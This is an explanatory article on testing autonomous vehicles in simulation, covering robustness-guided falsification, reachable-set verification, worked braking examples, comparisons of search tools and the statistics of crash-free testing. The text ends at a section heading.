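# Falsification Testing of Autonomous Vehicles in Simulated Environments Using Reachability Analysis

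## What do falsification and reachability analysis mean for an autonomous vehicle?

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, using readings from cameras and other sensors. Its makers need to know whether it can hit something before it does so in traffic. Road testing is a poor way to find out, because ensuring an acceptable level of safety would take tens of billions of miles, according to a RAND Corporation report cited in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022). Much of the testing therefore takes place in simulation, where a crash injures no one and damages no vehicle.

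Engineers can check a simulated vehicle for collisions in two ways. Falsification searches for one run that ends in a collision, which engineers can then study. Reachability analysis computes every state the vehicle could get into, and if none of them is a collision, this proves that the model contains no crash. Either method can end without an answer, which is the main reason for combining them.

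### The loop from camera to brakes

A camera-driven vehicle repeats one short cycle. The camera takes a picture, a neural network processes it, a controller turns the network's output into a command such as "brake at half strength", the vehicle moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the whole cycle as one equation:

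s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

It reads from the inside out. The state s(t) is the few numbers that matter for the motion at step t, such as a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead. P is the camera, which maps a state to an image. C maps the image to an action, and includes both the neural network and any control code behind it. The dynamics f map the current state and the action to the next state. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Habeeb, Deka and colleagues described both parts of C for a drone. A fixed matrix converts the network's output into a velocity, which the drone holds in a straight line until the next image.

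Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the camera records next. If the network brakes slightly late, the car gets closer to the obstacle and the camera records a different image, so the network's next mistake may be larger or smaller. Testing the network on a fixed set of photographs, however large, does not show where the car will end up.

The sequence of states s(0), s(1), s(2), ... is a trajectory. If nothing in the loop is random, the starting state fixes the whole trajectory, so asking whether the vehicle can crash means asking which starting states lead to a crash. The starting state is no longer enough when other road users can behave in different ways. For example, *Course Reader Principles of Safe Autonomy (ECE484)* (Mitra, 2026) models a car in front that may take any speed within a range at every step, so a single starting state has many trajectories.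 The same methods apply to such models, but there is more to search and more to bound. The examples below keep the starting state as the only unknown.

An analysis needs an initial region, which is the set of starting states to consider, for instance all gaps from 18 to 20 m combined with all speeds from 9 to 10 m/s. It also needs a safety requirement, which in Mitra's definition forbids certain bad states at every moment of every run. An example is "The car never comes within half a metre of another car." "The car does at least 28 miles to the gallon" is also a requirement, but not a safety requirement.

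A vehicle that never moves meets most safety requirements, so researchers often also require it to reach a destination. Habeeb and colleagues define the reach-avoid question as whether every trajectory from the initial region reaches a target region without touching an obstacle on the way. They also assume that the drone always advances at more than some minimum speed, and that the target is everything beyond a certain plane. Together, these assumptions limit how long any run can last. A drone that starts 100 m short of the plane and never advances at less than 5 m/s crosses it within 20 seconds, so the analysis doesn't need to cover anything after that.

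### From a requirement to a number

"Never cause a collision" sounds precise enough until someone tries to program it. Zhao and colleagues go through the repairs. "Cause" involves blame, which is a legal matter, so it becomes "be in". "Never" needs an end point, so it becomes "never within the next T seconds". What remains fits into signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time:

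G[0,T] (d ≥ 0)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle and G stands for "always", so the formula means that the distance never falls below zero between time 0 and time T.

A plain yes or no is not much help to someone searching for a crash, because a run that misses by ten metres and a run that misses by a hand's breadth both come out as "yes". Robustness repairs this. It is a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and its size gives the margin. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the idea in 2009 for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. The rules are short. In the version that Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use, a condition such as d ≥ 0 has the robustness d. "Not" flips the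 sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over the time window and "eventually" the largest. For the collision formula this gives

robustness = the smallest distance d(t) over the whole run.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the rule with a different requirement, that a car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 in that window and has a robustness of about 0.4. Another reaches 120.2 and has a robustness of about −0.2, which makes it a counterexample, a trajectory that violates the requirement. The car in the first run also exceeds 120 shortly after the window ends, but this is not a violation because the formula covers only the first 20 seconds.

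Formulas can also rule out controllers that avoid a collision by stopping too early. In the braking test that Geng and colleagues ran, the car must never touch the stopped vehicle and must stop no more than 3.5 m behind it. The robustness is then the smaller of two values: the minimum distance between the vehicles during the run, and 3.5 m minus the final distance. If the car stops more than 3.5 m away, the robustness is negative.

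### One braking car, three kinds of answer

Take a car that brakes at a constant 3 m/s² towards a stopped car. Leave the camera out for now: the brakes come on at the first instant and stay on. If the gap is d₀ metres and the speed v₀ metres per second at the start, the gap after t seconds is

d(t) = d₀ − v₀t + 1.5t²

until the car stands still after v₀/3 seconds. By then it has covered v₀²/6 metres, so the smallest distance, and with it the robustness, is d₀ − v₀²/6. A negative value is the distance by which the car would have overshot if the stopped car had not been in the way.

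| Gap at start | Speed at start | Braking distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 9 m/s | 13.5 m | 6.5 m |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 16.7 m | 3.3 m |
| 18 m | 9 m/s | 13.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 18 m | 10 m/s | 16.7 m | 1.3 m |
| 15 m | 9 m/s | 13.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 16.7 m | −1.7 m |

A test runs the car from one starting state. From 19 m at 9.5 m/s, the car stops with about 4 m to spare, but this result covers only one of the infinitely many starting states in the region. Mitra quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none.

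Suppose the engineer widens the range of gaps to 15 to 20 m and keeps the speeds at 9 to 10 m/s. Some starts now lead to crashes, all in the corner of the region where the gap is short and the speed high. This corner makes up about 8% of the region, so ten starts drawn at random would all miss it roughly four times in ten. The engineer would then see ten passes and be falsely reassured.

Falsification uses the robustness to search more effectively than random sampling would. The search simulates one starting condition, records its robustness, and picks the next one to try to lower that value. In this example a shorter gap or a higher speed always lowers the robustness, so even a crude search ends at the shortest gap and highest speed allowed, 15 m and 10 m/s. From there the car hits the stopped one after about 2.3 seconds, still moving at a little over 3 m/s. Real problems are seldom this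 simple. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that the nested minimums and maximums in the formula, together with the complexity of the simulator, usually make the robustness jagged, with many local minima.

On the original region, with gaps of 18 to 20 m, the same search would settle at 18 m and 10 m/s, with a robustness of 1.3 m. The formula for this car is simple enough to see that no worse case exists there. With a real simulator, the search would run out of time without anyone knowing whether a worse case existed.

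Verification means proving that no trajectory from the initial region violates the requirement, and reachable sets are one way to do this. The analysis follows the whole region at once instead of a single car. After one second, every car that started in the region has a gap between 9.5 and 12.5 m. After two seconds the gaps lie between 4 and 8 m, after three between 1.5 and 6.5 m, and when the last car has stopped, between 1.3 and 6.5 m. The gap never grows during a run, so the last interval contains the smallest distance of every run. Because that interval does not include zero, the region is safe. These few intervals cover infinitely many trajectories, which, as Habeeb and colleagues note, simulating them one by one could not do.

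The computation also works in reverse. A backward reachable set contains every state that leads to a bad state. Here it consists of all starting states with d₀ smaller than v₀²/6. It overlaps the region with gaps of 15 to 20 m but not the region with gaps of 18 to 20 m.

### Why a set that touches the obstacle proves nothing

The exact set of states a system can reach often cannot be computed. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review results showing that for many systems no algorithm can decide in general whether a given state is reachable. These include systems whose motion follows polynomial differential equations in three or more variables, and some simple hybrid automata, which are models that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

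Practical tools compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, which contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. They build it from shapes that a computer can store and move efficiently, such as boxes, polyhedra or ellipsoids. If the over-approximation doesn't touch the obstacle, neither does the true reachable set, and the proof holds. If it does touch the obstacle, the overlap may contain only states that the vehicle can't reach.

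Suppose the analysis of the braking car can only guarantee that the braking lies between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s². At 2.5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 20 m to stop, so if it starts 18 m from the obstacle, the computed set extends 2 m past the obstacle. No car in the region behaves like that, since they all brake at 3 m/s². The crash is a spurious counterexample caused by the loose bound. If the engineer can tighten the bound to between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s², the car stops about 0.8 m short of the obstacle even in the worst case, and the proof succeeds.

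Bounds derived by hand can also be loose. Mitra works through a similar two-car problem and bounds the braking distance by multiplying the initial speed by the braking time, which gives v₀²/3 for a car that brakes at 3 m/s². The argument is short and correct, but the bound requires more than 33 m of warning for a car that needs 17 m, so it certifies none of the starts in the table.

Geng and colleagues turn all this into three verdicts. From the over-approximation they compute a lower and an upper bound on the robustness of every run from a region:

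- If the lower bound is zero or more, every run satisfies the requirement.
- If the upper bound is below zero, every run violates it. Gaps of 12 to 13 m at 9 to 10 m/s would be such a case, since even the best of those starts ends half a metre too far.
- If zero lies in between, the verdict is "unknown".

The middle case is a small exception to the rule that contact with the obstacle proves nothing, because when the whole set is in violation, every trajectory in it is too.

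An "unknown" result can have two causes, which Geng and colleagues distinguish by calling a cell (a piece of the initial region) loose or mixed. A loose cell contains only safe starts or only unsafe ones, but the bounds are too wide to show it. A mixed cell contains both, so tighter bounds can never certify the whole cell. The region with gaps of 15 to 20 m is mixed, so it has to be divided. The part with gaps of 17 m or more is safe throughout, and so is the rest at speeds up to 9.4 m/s. These two cuts leave about a quarter of the region undecided, and all the crashes are in that quarter.

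Both causes produce an interval that contains zero, so the bounds alone cannot distinguish them. Simulated runs can help. A crash and a safe run from the same cell show that it is mixed, whereas a crash alone could also come from a cell with loose bounds and only unsafe starts. A single crash, such as one from the start at 15 m and 10 m/s, is still enough to show that the region is unsafe. If the search finds no crash, the engineer has some reason, though no proof, to suspect loose bounds and refine them. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes verification and falsification as best-effort searches, one for a proof and the other for a counterexample, and notes that failing to find either leaves the question open. It therefore makes sense to run them side by side, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026)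 describes a procedure that does. In each cell, a falsifier simulates a dense sample of starts and repeats any apparent failure in higher-precision arithmetic, while a second computation encloses the trajectories of every state in the cell.

### Synthetic scenes and the trouble with cameras

Habeeb and colleagues define a synthetic scene as a set of coloured triangles, specified by corner points in space, a colour for each point, and a record of which points form triangles. Rendering computes the image that a camera at a given position in the scene would capture. A driving simulator such as CARLA, in which Geng and colleagues set their braking test, adds moving vehicles with their physics and keeps the loop running. An engineer can start a run from any state and repeat it exactly. The simulator also records the exact distance to every obstacle at every step, which the robustness formula requires.

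Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tests are faster, cheaper and more flexible than road tests, but note persistent doubts about their realism. Mitra says that a proof about a model does not prove anything about the vehicle itself. It can still serve as evidence, and it forces engineers to write down their assumptions. The braking example assumed a deceleration of 3 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², a car starting at 18 m and 10 m/s crashes, even though the proof remains correct for a car that brakes at 3 m/s².

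That example was also easy because the braking did not depend on a picture. With a camera involved, the analysis has to apply P to a whole range of states before it can determine anything about the braking. For most cameras, there is no equation for P. Even in a scene of plain triangles with an idealised pinhole camera, rendering is a procedure that projects each triangle, rounds its corners to whole pixels, and keeps whichever triangle is nearest. In a detailed scene, Geng and colleagues see no usable formula from state to image.

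Image size is also a problem. The images in their tests are small and grey, 96 by 96 pixels, yet they already turn a state of two numbers into 9,216 inputs for the network. The sample camera in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours, which would give about 6.2 million inputs. A tool that gives every pixel its own range of brightness lets the pixels vary independently, so it includes many images that no camera would ever take. The controller's response to those images widens the bounds on the braking, which produces spurious crashes like the one above.

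Geng and colleagues measured how much of the excess comes from this source. They replaced the camera with a learned image generator, which their tools could analyse, and compared the computed sets with densely simulated ones on four control problems. The image part of the loop (generator and controller together) accounted for 67% to 78% of the over-approximation on average, and the vehicle's motion accounted for the rest. The image share was 36% to 62% for the smallest starting regions and 83% to 96% for the largest. This is awkward because an engineer would most like to check large regions in one go.

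The network itself adds to the difficulty. Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, note that such networks can have billions of parameters, are sensitive to slight changes in the surroundings, and lack formal specifications. Nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", for example, whereas "the distance never falls below zero" can be written in one line.

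Corso, Moss and colleagues wrote in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) that formal verification is often infeasible because autonomous systems are complex. The methods they survey instead treat the vehicle as a black box. They run it in a simulated environment, observe what happens, and use the result to choose the next run.

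## How does a search find unsafe behaviour when the simulator is a black box?

A falsifier that treats the simulator as a black box controls only the input, a list of numbers and choices that fixes one run, such as the car's starting speed, a pedestrian's walking pace or the colour of a parked van. From run to run, it changes this list to try to push the robustness below zero. Written as a formula, it looks for

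min over x of ρ(sim(x))

where x is the input, sim(x) the trajectory and ρ its robustness.

With a camera in the loop, the falsifier can only find which change to x lowers the robustness by trial and error. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) reports that a single test on a driving simulator can take several minutes.

The input also has to be a finite list of numbers, although a driver can move a pedal in infinitely many ways. Testers usually choose the pedal position at a few moments and interpolate between them. In the speed-limit example of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, seven throttle values and three brake values describe 50 seconds of driving, so the search has ten numbers to choose. With three evenly spaced brake values, a quick tap on the brake ten seconds into the run can't occur in any test.

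S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox from 2011, implements this loop. The user supplies a model, a temporal-logic formula and a range for every input, and the toolbox searches for the run with the lowest robustness. Breach is a similar toolbox. Both let the user choose the rule that picks the next run, and this choice matters a good deal.

### Ways to pick the next run

Random sampling ignores the robustness and draws each input independently, so it can't get stuck, but it also doesn't move toward failures. The number of possible inputs grows quickly with the number of parameters. In *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022) tested an emergency braking system in CARLA with one pedestrian crossing the road. They varied only the two starting positions, the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, and the weather. With 4 to 25 values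 for each, this gives 100,000 different runs.

Simulated annealing changes the current input slightly and simulates the result. It keeps any change that lowers the robustness, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. This lets it escape shallow local minima early and settle later. It fails when it settles in the wrong minimum, or when small changes to the input don't affect the robustness. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases (2018)*, S-TaLiRo ran 100 times with its default annealing on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. For two simple controllers, it sometimes timed out without finding a failure, although the paper's own method always found one.

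Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each input. It fits a statistical model to all the runs so far, then uses it to estimate the robustness of untried inputs and the uncertainty of each estimate. It next tries an input whose estimated robustness is low or highly uncertain. This suits slow simulators, but the model usually assumes that similar inputs give similar robustness. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues warn in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) that requirements with several parts can break this assumption and slow the search considerably. Karunakaran and colleagues add that the method can handle only a limited number of parameters.

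Genetic algorithms keep a small population of runs, combine and alter the most promising ones, and discard the rest. If they favour runs that come close to a collision, the population soon consists of near-copies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, examined 100 consecutive steps of one such tool, AV-Fuzzer, and found that most of its collisions were of a single type. Their own search first collects conflicts, where two vehicles reach the same spot within a short time of each other, and then tries to turn them into collisions. On a straight road, it found up to 12 types of collision in Baidu's Apollo driving software, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for another tool, MOSAT.

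Tree search builds a run piece by piece. It simulates a few seconds, tries several continuations (the car ahead brakes, swerves or carries on), and extends the branches that look most dangerous. Elimelech and colleagues point out two restrictions. The method requires choices to be made during the run, so it doesn't help with a scene that is fixed from the start. It also checks unfinished runs, which works for "never collide" but not for "reach the destination", since every run fails that requirement until the car arrives.

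Colours and car models have no natural order, so a search can't move "a little way" from red towards white. They can be tested instead with a covering array, a short list of runs where, for any two parameters, every pair of values occurs at least once. Covering triples or larger groups takes more runs. The idea comes from software testing, where combinations of two to four inputs account for more than 90% of failures. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used a covering array for a street scene with 16 parameters and about 31 billion combinations, and covered all 2,562 pairs in 47 runs.

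The list can't cover every triple of values. Three parameters with five values each can combine in 125 ways, and 47 runs contain at most 47 of them. If the car crashes only with a white van of one particular model and a white pair of trousers, the list will probably miss the crash.

### Sim-ATAV: a neural network in the loop

The street scene comes from Sim-ATAV, a test framework that Tuncali and colleagues built around S-TaLiRo and the robot simulator Webots. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, walks to the far lane and turns back. Webots renders the view from the front of the approaching car, and SqueezeDet, a small neural network, marks the vehicles and pedestrians in the image. A simple controller brakes as hard as it can if it predicts a collision, and also steers away when time is short.

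Crashes were easy to provoke with such a basic controller, so the researchers looked for "glancing" cases, with a robustness close to zero, in which the car barely hits or misses something. Designers learn more from these than from a crash that no car could have avoided. The researchers tested three strategies 20 times each, with 200 runs each time. Pure random sampling ended furthest from zero on average. Starting with the 47 covering-array runs and then sampling the positions and walking speed at random did better, and replacing that random sampling with annealing did best. In one covering-array run, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the test car steered around it. Annealing kept the colours, adjusted the positions and speed, and produced a rear-end collision.

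*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger version that adds simple models of radar and of lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The car's software groups the lidar points into clusters and estimates from each cluster's size whether it is a pedestrian or a car. For radar, it uses the strength of the echo. A few rules then merge the results, taking each object's type from the camera and its position from lidar or radar. The simulator also tracks which objects are physically visible to each sensor, so a requirement can avoid counting a pedestrian hidden behind a van as a camera error.

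The researchers wrote five requirements in signal temporal logic:

- R1: the car never collides with anything.
- R2: a sensor detects every visible object within a set time.
- R3: a sensor doesn't misjudge an object's position by too much for too long.
- R4: no collision follows shortly after a sensor has missed or misplaced a visible object.
- R5: the car doesn't brake hard for long without need, or release the brakes three times in quick succession.

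R4 is the most useful of these for debugging. A search for any collision tends to find crashes where the other driver was impossible to avoid, whereas a violation of R4 is a crash that comes just after a sensor error. The researchers acknowledge that the error may not have caused the crash.

| Scene | Requirement | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out beside parked cars | R1 | 195 covering array + 300 annealing | 67 + 5 |
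| Same | R2 | Same 195 + 300 annealing | 65 + 8 |
| Same | R4 | Same 195 + 300 annealing | 67 + 12 |
| Left turn, oncoming car runs a red light | R4 | 58 | Stopped at first failure |
| Two cars turn left across each other | R5 | 232 | Stopped at first failure |

In the left-turn scene, the software misjudged the position of the oncoming car, predicted no collision and braked too late. In the violation of R5, the car released its brakes at 5.46, 5.6 and 5.85 seconds, although according to the simulator's prediction the two cars would never have come within half a metre of each other. No experiment tested R3.

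Some of the 67 collisions in the pedestrian scene may have more to do with physics than with the network. The car's starting position puts it 1.4 seconds from the pedestrian when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. At the top speed of 30 m/s, that is 42 m, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop. Annealing added few failures, but its task was harder because it started from runs that the car had passed. Its contribution is hard to judge because the researchers didn't compare it with 300 random runs this time.

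### Analysing the network and the car separately

Sim-ATAV runs the network inside the full loop for every test. In 2017, Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia proposed a method that needs less computation, called compositional falsification. As Tuncali and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the network's mistakes on still images, then uses simulation to check whether those mistakes make the whole car unsafe.

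To decide which images to look at, the method temporarily replaces the network with two extreme stand-ins, one that always recognises the obstacle and one that never does. This step needs no images, so a falsifier can do many runs quickly. The braking car from the previous section starts with a gap of 15 to 20 m and a speed of 9 to 10 m/s. In about 8% of this region, it crashes even with perfect recognition, so a better network wouldn't help. Everywhere else, it stops in time if it recognises the obstacle at once and crashes if it never does, so the outcome depends on the network.

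The next step generates pictures of these situations, varying details such as the obstacle's position and the brightness, and collects the ones that the network gets wrong. These are only candidates for unsafe behaviour, because one wrong answer may not cause a crash. From 18 m at 10 m/s, the car has 1.3 m to spare and uses it up in 0.13 seconds, so at 20 images per second, three missed images in a row are enough for a crash. From 20 m at 9 m/s, a crash takes about 15 missed images in a row. The last step therefore runs full simulations of the candidates with the real network back in the loop.

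This saving can leave images from some positions unchecked. A real network is right in some images and wrong in others, which can bring the car to positions that neither stand-in would have led to. Tuncali and colleagues avoid this by searching on the behaviour of the full loop from the beginning, but they have to render every image of every run.

### Scenic and VerifAI

In Sim-ATAV, the engineer builds one scene by hand and lets a few things vary. With Scenic, a programming language that Daniel Fremont and colleagues published in 2019, the engineer can describe a distribution of scenes in a few lines. For example, a program might specify a parked car 15 to 25 m ahead, within half a metre of the kerb and at a slight angle to it, on any suitable stretch of road on the map. Each time the program runs, it draws values for everything left open, discards any draw that breaks a condition, such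 as one that puts two cars in the same place, and outputs a complete scene for the simulator. Programs can also describe how the other road users behave. Researchers have restaged scenes from Scenic programs with a real car on a test track.

VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research community, searches the set of inputs that the Scenic program defines. It replaces random draws that ignore earlier results with a sampler that uses them, and it computes the robustness of each simulation. It also records the failures in a table so an engineer can look for what they have in common. One of its samplers uses the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of scenes, keeps those with the lowest robustness, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again.

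Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared this cross-entropy sampler with an attacker that learns to drive. The system under test combined conventional adaptive cruise control with MOBIL, a standard rule for changing lanes. The attacker drives ahead of the other cars and has to make them crash into each other without coming to harm itself. It senses the road through simulated lidar, controls its own steering and acceleration, and improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The sampler instead fills in a manoeuvre template.

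On a single lane, the template sampler found about 528 failures per 1,000 runs on average, against 104 for the learned attacker. On a road with several lanes, the attacker found more, 155 to 118. Chang and colleagues conclude that the attacker uses its runs more efficiently there, which is true per run but not per second. Its runs took 7.2 seconds each and the sampler's took 2.2, so the attacker found a failure about every 47 seconds and the sampler about every 19. The paper also reports that the attacker's crashes look more like ordinary driving. The measured differences point that way, but they are smaller than the spread between the only four repetitions. A better reason to use a learned attacker is that nobody has to guess the dangerous manoeuvre in advance.

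### Meta-planning: reusing the start of a run

Most of these methods simulate every run from the beginning, which is often wasteful. Suppose a car drives past three obstacles without hitting any, and the tester then moves the last one. The new run is identical to the old one until the car gets close enough for its sensor to detect the change. Elimelech and colleagues reuse that part of the old run. They place the sensor in the altered scene at successive points along the old trajectory, and restart the simulation from the first point where the new reading differs from the old one. The comparison doesn't require running the controller or simulating the physics, so it takes much less computation than repeating the drive.

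The search decides which obstacle to move using a method adapted from robot motion planning. A motion planner looks for a route from a start to a goal by growing a tree of positions that the robot can reach. In "meta-planning", each position in the tree is a complete simulated scene, consisting of the obstacles, the car's trajectory among them, and everything that its sensor recorded. A move shifts some obstacles and updates the rest of the scene. The goal is any scene in which the car fails its task, and the route through the tree to that scene doesn't matter. Formally, the planner steers a larger system that includes the car and the obstacles, but it has only partial control of that system because it can't move the car directly.

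The planner in the main experiment is a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), a standard method in robotics. In 80% of its steps, it picks the scene in which the car came closest to a collision and moves some of its obstacles. In the other 20%, it draws a random layout and works from the most similar scene already in the tree, so that the search doesn't keep varying one near miss without finding a collision.

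The test car had to follow a winding track past three round obstacles. A neural network steered it using images made from simulated lidar; there was no camera. Reinforcement learning had trained this network until it stopped improving, and the falsifier knew nothing about its insides. Elimelech and colleagues ran each method 20 times per track and counted both the runs and the control cycles (sense, decide, move) that it took to find a failure. The averages for the shortest and longest tracks were:

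| Method | Short track: runs | Short track: cycles | Long track: runs | Long track: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, random tree, any obstacle position | 117 | 3,731 | 195 | 14,547 |
| Meta-planning, always from the nearest miss | 78 | 2,509 | 143 | 10,372 |
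| Meta-planning, RRT comparing layouts | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |
| Meta-planning, RRT comparing layouts and trajectories | 72 | 2,397 | 120 | 8,250 |

On the long track, the best version needed about a third as much simulation as random sampling. Most of the gain came from choosing better scenes, which cut the number of runs from 240 to 110. Reuse contributed the rest by cutting the average run from 91 cycles to 68. Comparing trajectories as well as layouts made the search itself slightly more effective, but it required simulating every random layout, which offset the gain.

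On the short track, where failures were easy to find, the genetic algorithm and the simplest tree did worse than random sampling. Bayesian optimisation used a standard software package's default settings, so expert tuning might have improved its results. The experiment covers only one network on a flat track with stationary obstacles, and Elimelech and colleagues say that other methods may do better elsewhere. Reuse works only if the change is out of sight at first. Changing the weather alters the first camera image, so nothing can be reused.

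Naziri and Stocco reuse runs in a more realistic setting. Their tool, Foresee, takes crash-free runs in CARLA and uses speeds and positions to predict where another road user nearly got in the way. It cuts out a short clip around that moment, swaps the other vehicle for a different model or changes its steering, and simulates only the clip. In a study with 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing the moments at random and was 2.5 times as fast. It also exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor.

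### How the tools compare

Developers compare their falsifiers at ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition on shared benchmark problems. Its latest falsification report is *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that in the 2024 edition, the tools found failures about equally often on most problems but differed widely in how many simulations they needed. FReaK, which learns a simpler model of the system and searches that model, needed very few.

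LLM-Falsifier, published by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues in September 2026, uses a large language model to propose the next input. Besides the robustness, the model receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the curves from earlier runs and the moment at which each run came closest to a violation. The names let it use information that a numerical optimiser can't, such as the fact that "throttle" makes a car go faster. On the 2025 benchmarks, LLM-Falsifier needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools for 14 of 21 requirements, and for six of them its first input usually caused a violation.

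The number of simulations doesn't include the computation used to choose them. Corso and colleagues noted that the most successful tool of 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems, but only after a training phase, and they suggested comparing running times as well. The number also omits the computation a language model uses when it reasons at length before each proposal. It is still a sensible measure for a camera-driven car whose simulations last minutes, but the benchmarks, which include an automatic gearbox, a fuel controller and an F-16 aircraft, are very different from such a car. Knowing what a throttle does is little help in predicting which van a neural network will fail to detect.

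### What a search without a crash is worth

Suppose that one start in 10,000 leads to a crash. A random run then misses with a probability of 0.9999, and 10,000 independent runs all miss with a probability of

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

If one random start in 10,000 leads to a crash, an engineer who simulates 10,000 random starts has a 37% chance of seeing no crash. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 runs. At roughly 43 seconds each, the pace of Sim-ATAV's annealing runs, they would take about 15 days for one scene and one version of the software.

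After 10,000 random runs without a crash, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one start in 3,300 leads to a crash. If 10,000 cars each meet the situation once a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about three crashes a day. The limit holds only for the distribution that the engineer sampled from. If fog is rarer in the Scenic program than on the road, the true rate may be higher.

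A guided search will often find a rare crash much sooner than random testing, but if it finds none, the engineer can't use the number of runs to bound the probability of a crash. That calculation needs independent runs, and in a guided search each run depends on earlier scores, so the runs cluster where those scores looked promising. How far the guidance helps also depends on the kind of failure. If a car brakes too late, robustness falls steadily as the gap shortens, and the search can follow the falling scores towards a crash. Neural networks can fail more abruptly. In one of Tuncali and colleagues' examples, SqueezeDet detected a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were white, it missed the car, and when the white car was a different model, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. Robustness scores from runs with a blue car don't indicate that these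 failures exist, so a robustness-guided search is no more likely to find them than a random one.

Reachable sets can narrow the search by ruling out harmless starting conditions beforehand. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* used a different kind of analysis, but it shows how much well-chosen starting conditions can help. Given 111 starting conditions computed by the paper's method, S-TaLiRo found a failure from every one in 43 seconds.

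## How do reachable sets steer the search towards a real failure?

With equations for the vehicle's motion, engineers can calculate in advance part of what a black-box search has to find by trial and error. If an over-approximation of the reachable set touches the obstacle, it shows which manoeuvres, speeds and times any crash would have to involve, though it doesn't prove that a crash can happen. Engineers can then limit the search to those cases.

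### Modes, guards and flowpipes

The car in the earlier braking example did the same thing from start to finish. Most driving software switches between behaviours, for instance from holding a set speed to keeping its distance from the car ahead. A hybrid automaton is a model of such a system. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019), in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, build it from these parts:

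- modes, such as "cruise" and "brake"
- continuous variables, such as the gap and the speed
- a flow for each mode, which is a differential equation for the way the variables change
- an invariant for each mode, which is the set of values that the variables may take there
- transitions between modes, each with a guard (the values at which the switch can happen) and a rule for resetting the variables
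- a starting mode and an initial region.

For example, a car approaches a stopped one, starting 20 to 25 m away at 9 to 10 m/s. In "cruise" mode it holds its speed, and the invariant is a gap of at least 16 m. The guard is a gap of exactly 16 m, where the car switches to "brake" mode and slows at 3 m/s². The switch resets no variables. A run of this automaton consists of a stretch of cruising followed by a stretch of braking, and the time spent in each mode is the dwell time.

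To cover all runs at once, a reachability tool computes a flowpipe. This is a chain of convex sets (shapes without dents or holes), each of which contains all the motion during one short time step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the first set for the cruising car has gaps from 19 to 25 m, the second from 18 to 24.1 m, and so on. Bogomolov and colleagues consider only linear flows, for which each set follows from the one before:

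Ω(i+1) = e^(AΔt) Ω(i) ⊕ βB

Here Ω(i) is the set for step i, Δt is the length of a step, and A is the matrix in the differential equation. Multiplying by e^(AΔt) moves every point of the set forward by one step. The last term enlarges the result by a small ball B, scaled by β, so that it still contains every reachable state.

Where the flowpipe meets a guard, the tool keeps the overlap, applies the reset rule and starts a new flowpipe in the next mode. For this car, the braking flowpipe starts at a gap of 16 m with speeds of 9 to 10 m/s. Several sets in the chain often overlap the same guard, so the tool puts one box around all the overlaps. This saves a lot of computation but adds states that no run can reach.

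### Joining the pieces of a crash

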